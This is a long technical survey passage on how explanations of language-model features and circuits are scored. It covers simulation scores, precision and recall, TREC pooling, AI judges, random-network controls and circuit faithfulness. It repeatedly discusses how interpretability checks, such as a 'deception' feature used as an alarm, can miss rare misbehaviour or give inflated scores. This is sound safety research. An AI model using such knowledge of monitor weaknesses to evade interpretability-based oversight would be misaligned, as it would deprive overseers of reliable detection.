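
Pearson correlation was already the basis of the best-known score for descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and then score them by simulation. GPT-4 reads a description and some excerpts, without seeing the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, computed over the tokens of all the excerpts together:

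r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the actual activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the neuron's activation, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Doubling every prediction, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves r unchanged.

Pearson correlation passes both tests above when the inputs are a fair sample. But it fails the extra-labels test on samples like those used for the simulation score, which had ten excerpts per neuron, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

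Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong, but the score can reflect the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the description would get a perfect score about 99.5 percent of the time.

They audited descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and found the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 already mentioned. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, then counted how many made the neuron fire. For the description "2000 and 2001", half of the sentences would contain "2001", however rare it is in ordinary text. One neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday". To measure recall, they searched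 a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fit the description.

The same approach would quickly show that most of description B's predictions are wrong. In a sample of 50 tokens that B predicts, the feature would fire on only two or three. Writing new sentences is easier than finding B's predictions in a million tokens, but it only works if the new sentences resemble the text that the model will actually process.

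Chen found another weakness in the simulation score by testing 400 of the same neurons. A predictor that gave every token the average activation of its excerpt had a mean score of 0.29, while GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, had 0.16. The predictor had an unfair advantage, since no description could supply the true averages, but its score shows that a simulator can score well by separating the strong excerpts from the random ones, without identifying which words the neuron responds to.

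Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons cause the behaviour that their descriptions suggest. For instance, the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers replaced some neurons' activations with the values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, though descriptions to do with numbers did a little better. The effect was much larger when the researchers chose neurons by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words, so the model did contain relevant neurons, but the descriptions were a poor guide to them. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way on any task.

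These error rates may not apply to newer tools, because GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and SAE features are meant to be easier to describe than single neurons. The problem with "2001" still applies, because it depends only on how rare the wrongly predicted text is and how few random excerpts the test contains.

### Four measures in place of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each description four scores and don't combine them.

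| Measure | How the researchers obtain it | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random natural texts | The description is too loose or simply wrong |
| Responsiveness | A language model rates natural texts for the concept, and the researchers compare activations on texts with and without it | The concept makes little difference to the feature |
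| Purity | The researchers use the same ratings to compute the average precision of the feature as a detector of the concept | The feature also fires strongly on other things |
| Faithfulness | The researchers turn the feature up or down and count how often the model's output expresses the concept | The feature does little to produce the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness are both AUROCs on a new scale, |2 × AUROC − 1|, which runs from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation. Faithfulness is the largest increase in concept-related outputs as a share of the largest increase possible. If 5 percent of outputs express the concept with the feature switched off, and 24 percent do at the most effective setting, faithfulness is 0.19 / 0.95, or 0.20. (The feature is the predictor throughout, so low purity corresponds roughly to low recall for the description, and low clarity to low precision.)

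One feature in their study fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the texts that activate it strongly do mention belts, but its clarity is low because most new sentences about belts don't activate it. An average of the measures would be middling and wouldn't show that the description is missing the words "under someone's".

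Puri and colleagues also checked whether descriptions with high simulation scores were better on other metrics. Among descriptions of features in Llama 3.1 8B, the top tenth by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole set, and had worse purity, which the simulation score doesn't measure.

No method of writing descriptions scored best on all four measures. For a set of SAE features in Gemma 2, descriptions based on the words that each feature promotes in the model's output had the highest faithfulness, 0.29, but the lowest clarity, 0.38. Descriptions based on the texts that fire the feature most strongly scored 0.57 for clarity and 0.21 for faithfulness. The gap was wider for ordinary neurons in the same model, where clarity averaged 0.67 and faithfulness 0.01. A team that only needed to know when a neuron fires could use those descriptions, but they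 would be almost no help to a team that needed to know how the neuron affects the model's output.

The four measures have to be read together, because clarity and responsiveness are AUROCs of the type that Oikarinen and colleagues found to score narrow descriptions too highly. For a feature that fires on all pets, the description "dog" would have nearly perfect clarity, since sentences about dogs fire the feature and few random texts mention a cat. Purity should reveal the problem if the rated texts include some about cats. Puri and colleagues' claim that the four measures are necessary and sufficient for judging whether a description matches its feature seems too strong. They acknowledge, for example, that faithfulness does not work well for features that suppress a concept, and a feature that suppresses refusals or warnings could matter a great deal to an auditor.

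### Features without a dependable score

A feature can look easy to interpret and still fail to fire on much of the text it seems to be about. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without using feature descriptions. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts the feature fired on. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor quality in the generated texts doesn't seem to be the cause, since human raters found 79 percent of the texts that failed to fire a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of those that did fire it.

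About 6 percent of well-scored features is a small share, but it covers only features that could be tested. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 firings in 2 million tokens and also dropped features that often stopped firing when they shortened the texts. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from a large SAE. The feature in the example of A and B fires 1,000 times per million tokens, so it would easily have enough examples, but one that fires five times per million would get no score. A feature for some rare and serious kind of misbehaviour could well be among those left out, and an average over the rest would not reveal it.

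Even a feature with plenty of examples may get a different score when those examples are redrawn. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same features in two models, using fresh random draws of firing examples, and measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. They treated anything below 0.5 as poor, and every metric fell below that. Fuzzing reached 0.35 and 0.16 in the two models, detection reached 0.18 and 0.07, and simulation and purity were at or slightly below zero. For every metric except fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

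Detection was the most stable of the four metrics overall, especially when the researchers changed the model that wrote the descriptions. But it uses AUROC, which penalizes broad descriptions only lightly, while simulation and purity use statistics that handle rare features better. Average scores over many features were fairly steady, so the noise matters less when comparing two SAEs. When certifying one feature, a score from a single draw is weak evidence and should be reported with the spread over several draws.

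### When the two errors have different costs

F1 gives a missed firing and a false prediction the same weight. This is also a choice about how much each error matters, though a much less extreme one than 999 to 1.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 deceptive tokens, and a safety team is choosing between two features to use as an alarm. Feature 1 fires on all 1,000 and also on 222 honest tokens. Feature 2 fires on 818 of the deceptive tokens and on nothing else. The description "deception" has an F1 of 0.90 for both features. If missing a deceptive token does as much harm as 50 false alarms, Feature 1's errors do as much harm as 222 false alarms, and Feature 2's do as much as 9,100.

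Search researchers use a weighted version of F1 called F-beta, in which one miss counts as much as β² false alarms. With β set to 7, one miss counts as much as 49 false alarms, and Feature 1 scores 0.996 and Feature 2 scores 0.82. The team has to state this ratio openly, so others can dispute it, and the same ratio affects how strong an activation should trigger the alarm. Unlike F1, F-beta also changes when the description and the feature swap roles, so the team has to say which one is the predictor. For certification, it is simpler to report precision and recall separately, with a minimum for each, along with how often the feature fires in the text where the team will use it.

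All of these scores give equal weight to every error of the same kind. Description A misses 100 of its feature's 1,000 firings. Those misses might be scattered among all sorts of text, or they might be every case in which a company hides a loss, and A's F1 would be 0.90 either way. A person could find out which by reading the 100 misses in an afternoon.

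## Choosing which examples are judged, and who judges them

The scores for descriptions A and B would require someone to check each description against all million tokens. In practice a judge reads a few dozen or a few hundred texts, and the score depends on how someone chose them. Search researchers faced this problem when their collections grew too large to read, and they have spent decades working out what errors their shortcut, pooling, introduces.

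### What pooling leaves unread

For each question in a TREC evaluation, the organisers take the top documents, traditionally the first 100, from every system's ranked list. They merge these into a pool, in an order that doesn't reveal which system found each document. An assessor reads the whole pool and marks each document relevant or not. Documents outside the pool go unread and count as irrelevant.

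Zobel examined early TREC collections in 1998 and found that pooling misses many relevant documents, so measured recall is generally too high. This does little harm in a contest if every system gains about equally. Pooling can hurt a system that took no part, because assessors will not have read any relevant document that only that system finds, and the document will count as an error.

To estimate this danger, researchers take one participating group, remove from the judgments the relevant documents that only that group found, and score the group's system again. The drop in score is roughly what the system would have lost if the group had joined after the judging was finished. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports average drops of 0.5 to 2.2 percent for several early collections. Scores change about as much when a different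 assessor judges the documents, so researchers considered those collections safe to reuse.

A collection from 2005 looked less safe. It held about a million news articles, and the organisers pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 systems. Most systems relied on the few words in each question's title. One, from the company Sabir Research, used 250 words that were common in documents already known to be relevant to the same question in an older collection. Its overall performance was slightly above the median, but about 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pools were relevant and had not been contributed by any other system. Without those judgments, its mean average precision (the AUPRC averaged over questions) would have been nearly a quarter lower, at 0.202 instead of 0.266.

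The cause was the size of the collection. Search systems sensibly rank documents that contain the title words first. In a small collection these soon run out, which leaves room in the pool for relevant documents that use other words, but in a large one they fill the whole pool. Buckley and colleagues conclude that a pool of constant size must fail as collections grow. They found the same crowding whether a question had few relevant documents or many.

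| Collection | Documents | Average pool per question | Share of collection read | Share of pool relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 news | 528,155 | 2,508 | 0.47% | 5.4% |
| News, 2005 | 1,033,461 | 756 | 0.07% | 17.4% |
| Web pages, 2004 | 25,000,000 | 1,189 | 0.005% | 18.3% |
| Web pages, 2005 | 25,000,000 | 906 | 0.004% | 23.0% |

Buckley and colleagues read the last column as a warning. If nearly a quarter of the pool is relevant, many more relevant documents probably lie just below the point where the assessors stopped.

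The test of leaving out one group's unique finds did not clearly reveal a problem with the web collections. For the 2005 collection, the average drop was only 3.9 percent. Nearly all the systems searched for title words, so each group found little that the others had not. The test can detect a bias only if at least one participant does not share it.

### Reading a sample from further down

Deeper pools would solve the problem in principle, but TREC could not pay for that much reading. One way to reduce the reading is to use the assessor's verdicts to choose the next document. If a document is relevant, the next one comes from the same system, and if it is irrelevant, that system loses its priority. In a trial by Buckley and colleagues, this method recovered 79 percent of the relevant documents in a pool while reading only 48 percent of the irrelevant ones. TREC could then afford pools about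 twice as deep, which is still not deep enough for 25 million pages.

Steering also introduces bias. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, describes a question with 324 relevant documents, more than the roughly 300 judgments available for it. One system had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, so a method that favoured productive systems took a third of the relevant documents it found from that system, at the expense of the others. Voorhees concludes that the aim should be an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest possible one, and adds that nobody knows how to guarantee such a set or prove that an existing one is unbiased.

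Random sampling is a better way to learn about the documents ranked below the pool. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) describes how TREC's assessors judged both a pool and a deep random sample in 2006 to measure how sparse and biased the pooled judgments were. Organisers can also sample at different rates, for example by reading every document down to rank 10, one in five from there to rank 100, and one in fifty below that. Each relevant document found in the lowest band then counts as about fifty, which lets organisers estimate how many relevant documents remain unread. Voorhees warns that the quality of such estimates varies widely with the exact sampling plan.

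Another remedy is to use a score that ignores unjudged documents, so that they don't count against a system. One such measure, bpref, is based only on how often a system ranks a document judged irrelevant above one judged relevant. But bpref cannot correct for bias in which documents were chosen for judging. On the two web collections, it ranked the systems in almost the same order as mean average precision did. This seemed reassuring at the time, but both scores used the same skewed set of judgments.

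### A feature's strongest firings

In search, producing a system's ranking takes almost no effort, but judging which documents are relevant takes a lot. The reverse is true for feature descriptions. Running the model on a text shows whether the feature fires, but a judge has to read the text to decide whether the description fits. Evaluators can therefore find every text where the feature fires. The texts that judges don't read are mostly ones where it doesn't fire, which is where all of a description's false positives occur.

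Many human studies show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask how well the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall. Even that recall is limited to the strongest activations. For a neuron in an image model, the description "a picture" would get full marks because it fits every input.

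Adding a few random texts barely tests precision. Description B, for example, makes 20,000 false predictions. On the 10 strongest firings and 10 random silent tokens, it gets every firing right and makes an average of 0.2 false predictions, with none in four tests out of five. Its precision therefore appears to be 10 / 10.2, or 98 percent, when it is really about 5 percent.

EleutherAI used a larger sample when it introduced detection scoring in 2024. It took five examples from each tenth of the feature's range of firing strength and added 20 random texts on which the feature did not fire. Covering the whole range was an improvement, because descriptions written from the strongest firings alone were too narrow and scored worse. EleutherAI put the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million features at $1,300, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. But 20 random texts would expose an error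 in description B only a third of the time, and EleutherAI itself called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". It also tried harder counterexamples, taken from texts on which similar features fire, but left the results in an appendix because it had not fully accounted for features that fire together.

Near misses like these show much faster that a description is too broad. But precision measured on them will usually be lower than the precision a user will see, whereas the figure from random texts was higher.

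The two fields' shortcuts also bias scores in opposite directions. Search organisers count unread documents as irrelevant, so a new system's score is more likely to be too low, and Buckley and colleagues could argue that published claims of improvement were still safe. A test on strong firings leaves out nearly all the silent text, which amounts to assuming that the description makes no mistakes there. The resulting score is too high, which is the more dangerous error when certifying a description.

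Scores also depend on the source of the texts. When van der Ben and colleagues scored features on four bodies of text, the choice of text accounted for half of the variation in detection scores in the larger of their two models. Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature for program code will rarely activate on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, and differences in subject matter hardly explain that. The researchers recommend reporting the texts used, how the examples were selected, the number of independent draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of score stability.

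### Weighting the sample

The sampling used below a pool also works for silent tokens. Suppose a judge reads all 1,000 tokens on which the feature fires and a random 1,000 of the 999,000 on which it is silent, and finds that description B fits 20 of the silent ones. Each sampled silent token represents 999, so B makes an estimated 20 × 999 = 19,980 false predictions. Its estimated precision is then 1,000 / (1,000 + 19,980), or about 5 percent. Without this weighting, the same judgments would give 1,000 / 1,020, or 98 percent again. Allowing for chance, the true precision is probably between 3 and 8 percent, so the estimate is accurate enough to reject B.

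Certifying a good description this way is much harder. Description A makes only 100 false predictions on the silent tokens, so a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none of them. But after finding none, the judge could not rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, almost 3,000 false predictions and a precision as low as 23 percent. If the judge happens to find one, it counts as 999 in the estimate, and the estimated precision drops to 47 percent. To show that A's precision is about 90 percent, the judge would have to read tens of thousands of silent tokens or concentrate on those where false predictions are likely.

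Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues take the second course in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the later version of their crowdsourcing study. They wanted the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept across 50,000 images. Paying people to label every image would cost about $600 for a single description. Instead, a cheap image model called SigLIP first guesses how well each image fits. The chance of showing an image to the raters then depends on how unusual both the activation and the guess are:

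q(x) = 0.8 × s(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

Here p is the chance of selection under plain random sampling, and s is proportional to |a × c|, where a is the neuron's activation and c is SigLIP's score, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Images that fit the description and activate the neuron are chosen most often, but images that seem to fit and don't activate it are also chosen far more often than ordinary ones. Because a fifth of the sampling is random, images that SigLIP scores wrongly still have some chance of selection. Weighting each rating by p/q then corrects for the uneven sampling. This method needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

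A second difficulty was that the raters gave the wrong answer about 23 percent of the time. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard. At that error rate, a rater would correctly mark about 38 of them as lizards and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. A majority vote of three raters would still wrongly mark about 6,700 images.

The researchers therefore weigh the ratings against how rare the concept is. If an image starts with a 5 percent chance of fitting the description, two votes out of three in favour raise the chance to only 15 percent, and three out of three raise it to 66 percent. A majority vote would treat the image as certain to fit in both cases. Accounting for rarity in this way required about a third as many ratings. Together, the two methods reduced the cost of a study of 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160.

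The best descriptions had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Methods that use language models to describe a neuron's strongest activations did no better than simpler ones. The winning method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. These results are for neurons in image classifiers, not SAE features.

Even with careful sampling, the score depended on how the researchers combined the ratings. In the 2025 version, the winning method scored 0.15 on one image model when every image had the same prior probability of fitting the explanation, and 0.24 when the priors came from SigLIP. It ranked first either way, but with a pass mark of 0.20, the same ratings would have led it to fail with equal priors and pass with SigLIP's.

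### Judges who disagree

System rankings in Voorhees's study probably survived a change of assessors partly because each score was an average over 48 questions, so an assessor's odd decisions on one question could be offset by decisions on others. A judge's mistakes on a single description can't be offset in this way.

When a feature is rare, small disagreements between judges also have large effects. Suppose one judge applies description A perfectly, except for accepting one in every hundred silent tokens that do not fit the description. That adds nearly 10,000 false predictions and lowers the measured precision from 0.90 to 0.08. A second judge who makes this mistake on one in a thousand such tokens would measure 0.45. Both judges make a good description look bad, although they agree with each other on about 99 percent of all tokens.

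In a test that uses only strong firings, leniency has the opposite effect, because a lenient judge accepts more of them and recall goes up. A team needs to know its judge's error rates before interpreting either score. It can estimate them by mixing in texts on which several careful people have already agreed. It can also get a second opinion on each silent text that the judge accepts. The first judge would accept only about ten such texts in a sample of 1,000, so checking them would take little time and would remove most of the error caused by wrongly accepted texts.

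### AI judges

Most judges of feature descriptions are now language models, and search researchers have been debating whether to use them as relevance judges. The case for doing so is strong when the aim is to rank systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises work by Thomas and colleagues, who found that language models labelled documents about as well as TREC's judges and much better than crowd workers. It also describes a large comparison by Upadhyay and colleagues, in which AI and human judgments produced similar overall rankings but agreed less well on individual questions. Certifying one explanation is more like scoring an individual question than ranking systems.

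*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap. It compares UMBRELA, a judge built on GPT-4o, with TREC's assessors on five years of data. They agreed moderately on individual passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when systems were ranked by mean average precision, UMBRELA and the assessors put 92 to 97 percent of the pairs of systems in the same order.

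AI judges also tend to err in one direction. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human assessors. When the models had to choose between relevant and irrelevant, 19 to 45 percent of their labels were too generous and 2 to 11 percent were too strict. Their average confidence was above 95 percent whether they were right or wrong, so discarding the less confident labels would not have helped much. Larger models may do better, but a team cannot assume that averaging over more texts will remove an AI judge's errors.

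Yu and colleagues also cite Alaofi and colleagues, who found that models overrate irrelevant passages that contain the query's words. A judge of explanations could make the same mistake with a text that mentions the word "deception" but doesn't involve any deception.

*NormasTCU* (2026) reports a similar generous bias in an AI judge on a specialised Brazilian Portuguese collection. The judge was good enough to compare systems on two scores that give more credit for relevant results near the top of the list, but not on precision or recall within the first ten results. Precision and recall are much closer to what a certificate for an explanation has to report.

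Some researchers object to AI judges on principle. Meng and colleagues quote Soboroff's argument that asking a computer whether a document is relevant is no different from asking it to search. On this view, an AI judge is just another search system whose answers are treated as correct, so a system better than the judge is marked down wherever the two disagree. The evaluation becomes circular when the judge and the system are the same model or closely related models.

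To measure this, Meng and colleagues took eight re-rankers (models that reorder search results) from three families and used each to judge all eight and a plain keyword search. The judges gave the highest scores to their own rankings, then to those of models from the same family, and then to the rest. By contrast, Yu and colleagues cite a study by Balog and colleagues that found no general bias among AI judges towards AI-written text, even from the same family. That study addresses a somewhat different question, though, because a judge can be neutral about who wrote a text and still rate relevance as other models in its family do.

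*TRUE* (2025) uses an OpenAI model to generate the reasoning and Llama models to make the judgments, in order to limit circularity. This should reduce favouritism within a model family, but it cannot remove errors that both families make. AI labels still bunched towards the middle of the scale, which lowered scores that depend on ranking.

Interpretability researchers often use the same model to write a description and to judge it. Bills and colleagues did this with GPT-4, and EleutherAI did it with Llama 3 70B in most of its experiments. Suppose the model uses "deception" to mean only deception in earnest, and reads the word the same way when it judges. The description would score well on the poker player and the magician, but an engineer who took the word in its ordinary sense would get both wrong. If the score falls when a person or a model from another family judges the same texts, the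 description probably depends on something it does not state.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that scores based on descriptions make it hard to separate how interpretable a feature is from how well its description was written and judged. Someone certifying a description doesn't need to know whether it is badly written or the feature has no simple meaning, because it should fail either way, but a good description should not fail because of a bad judge.

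Letting an AI write the test texts does not avoid the problem. In *GenTREC*, Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write documents for TREC's questions and counted each one as relevant to the question that prompted it, but only 83 percent were. The resulting collection ranked search systems much as TREC's collections did on some measures, but very differently on precision in the first ten results. Huang and colleagues also used texts written by GPT-3.5 to measure the precision of neuron descriptions. If 17 percent of such texts did not fit the description, even a perfect description would have a measured precision of about 0.83. A person should therefore check a sample of the generated texts before counting misses as errors in the description.

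### When the answer key is at fault

There is no simple way to count hits and misses for circuits, so researchers sometimes compare an AI's explanation with one published by experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on six published circuit analyses. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 was given the components of each circuit and ran experiments to work out what each component did. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to the experts'. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

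The experts' explanations were not always reliable. One study had described a component of the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before each position. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

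The models had also seen some of the answers in training. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When asked about this circuit without any experimental results, Claude listed specific components and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised it. This was not obvious from the agent's work, because Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For some other circuits, Claude could guess a plausible explanation from the task alone.

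Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to find out how much the agent relied on its memory. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled part exceeded about 70 percent, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have been recovering the pattern from noisy data or filling the gaps from memory, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. It is safer to test the agent on an unpublished circuit, ideally in a model trained after the agent's training data was collected.

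Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. If two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers swapped every pair of heads in five of the circuits and scored each proposed grouping by how well it put interchangeable heads together. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The AI systems averaged close to zero, though some of their runs matched or beat the experts. No judge has to read anything to produce this score, so leniency and memory cannot inflate it directly. But it tests only which heads belong together, so a correct group could still have the wrong description.

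## Testing against random networks and by intervention

In Haklay and colleagues' proposed head-swapping test, the experts' low scores looked good only because random groupings scored even lower. Most scores for explanations come without such a comparison. An interpretability score of 0.87 means little if the same method gives 0.87 to a model that has learned nothing.

To certify an explanation, researchers need to run the same method on a null control, such as a random network, where there is nothing to find. If the explanation makes a causal claim, they also need to intervene by changing the part of the model it describes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

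### Ten thousand features and a dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that apparently responded to the photographs' emotional content. The analysis tested each of the many places in the scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests.

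The same arithmetic applies to a search through SAE features. Suppose a team tests 10,000 features for a link with deception, using a test with a false positive rate of 1 percent. If none of the features is related to deception, the team should still expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false positives. If ten features are related and the test catches them all, the team will have about 110 candidates, and only one in eleven will be real. The number of tests also includes those the team ran but didn't report. Trying five layers of 10,000 features each, with three cut-offs for firing and two wordings of the concept, would make 300,000 tests and about 3,000 false positives.

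The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any spurious find below 1 percent across 10,000 features, each feature must pass a threshold of one in a million, which misses many real but weak links. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of spurious finds among the features that pass. That suits a team looking for leads, which can tolerate a few false ones.

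The team could also choose its candidates on half of the texts and test them again on the other half. Only about one of the 100 spurious finds would then pass, if they were flukes of the particular texts. A feature that responds to something that usually accompanies deception would still pass, because that correlation is real.

### Comparing a model with random copies of itself

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. The researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe classified reviews as positive or negative better than chance.

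A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but other results of this kind are large enough to remain significant after it. A random network still passes on information about its input, so "wonderful" and "terrible" produce different activations. A probe can learn to tell them apart even though the network has learned nothing about reviews.

The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers infer it from a finite sample, so it should come with a margin of error and a test against a stated alternative. The simplest alternative is a network of the same design with random weights. Researchers run their method on the trained model, then on B random versions of it, and compute

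p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. To account for searching over many features, researchers can record the highest score that any feature reaches in each random version and compare the best score in the real network with those.

The researchers tried this on three probes, with 100 random versions each.

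| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, from BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is clearly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers are clearly better, and by much less |
| The latitude and longitude of named places, from Pythia-160M | Even the input layer does much better | The final layers are clearly better |

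The third probe shows that the apparent knowledge came from Pythia's word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before any further processing. These embeddings already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. The random versions in this test kept the trained embeddings, and their last layer still accounted for about 38 percent.

Failing such a test does not make a probe useless. A company that wants to sort reviews can use the first probe whether or not BERT's training had anything to do with its success. The firing claim stands, but the claim that the model has worked out the reviewer's opinion loses its support. (It isn't refuted either. The later layers did show a growing advantage over the random versions, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.)

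The choice of null also determines what the test measures. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all. Randomising all the weights except the embeddings tests whether the trained later layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is flexible enough to fit noise. A certificate should state which of these tests the explanation passed.

### Readable features in random networks

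Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked words. For the largest model, the ROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped.

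The scoring method can give low scores. When the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation, the scores fell to near chance. Random versions of the smallest models also scored relatively low, and an earlier study of one-layer models found a clear gap between trained and random ones.

Many of the descriptions of random networks were probably correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's firing was spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where features fired on one word or a few. "The word 'stop'" accurately describes a feature that fires on "stop", so it deserves its high score, but the score doesn't show whether the model has learned anything more abstract. Before relying on a "deception" feature, a team should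 check that it fires on deceptive passages without words such as "lie" or "trick", since a random network could easily have a feature for those words.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. Each SAE feature has a direction, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction of the activation when the feature fires. One baseline fixed these directions at random values. A second did the same with the weights that determine which texts fire each feature, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start.

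| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is only partly random, because its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, that still allows a direction to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, so this SAE could learn a lot. Even so, a difference of 0.03 in interpretability is weak evidence that a trained SAE has found the model's own concepts.

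Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. The SAEs reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If real models are similar, an SAE with a respectable reconstruction score would probably lack a feature for some rare kind of misbehaviour.

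Causal claims based on interventions also need null controls. Editing a fact is an intervention, and the last row of the table shows that the partly random SAE did it as well as the trained one.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit diagram implies that the components in it are enough to produce the behaviour. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit by overwriting its activations with zeros, an average, or values from a different input. They then measure how much of the behaviour remains, usually with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one.

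Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

The full score comes from the intact model, and the ablated score comes from the model with every component ablated. Faithfulness is 0 when the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 when it matches the intact model.

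Faithfulness depends heavily on the ablated score. Suppose the full model scores 3.0 and the circuit scores 2.5. Faithfulness is 2.0 / 2.5, or 80 percent, if the ablated score is 0.5, but 0.5 / 1.0, or 50 percent, if the ablated score is 2.0. If a safety case required 75 percent, the circuit would pass only with the lower ablated score. In practice, changing the ablation method would usually change the circuit's score too, because the method also determines what replaces the components outside the circuit.

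Faithfulness can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. A value of 3.48 suggests that components outside the circuit normally suppress the behaviour, so the circuit is missing part of the mechanism even though it easily produces the behaviour.

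Researchers can get a perfect score by calling the entire model the circuit, so they also want a circuit to be minimal, with no unnecessary components, and complete, with nothing relevant left out. They test completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model and checking whether both change in the same way.

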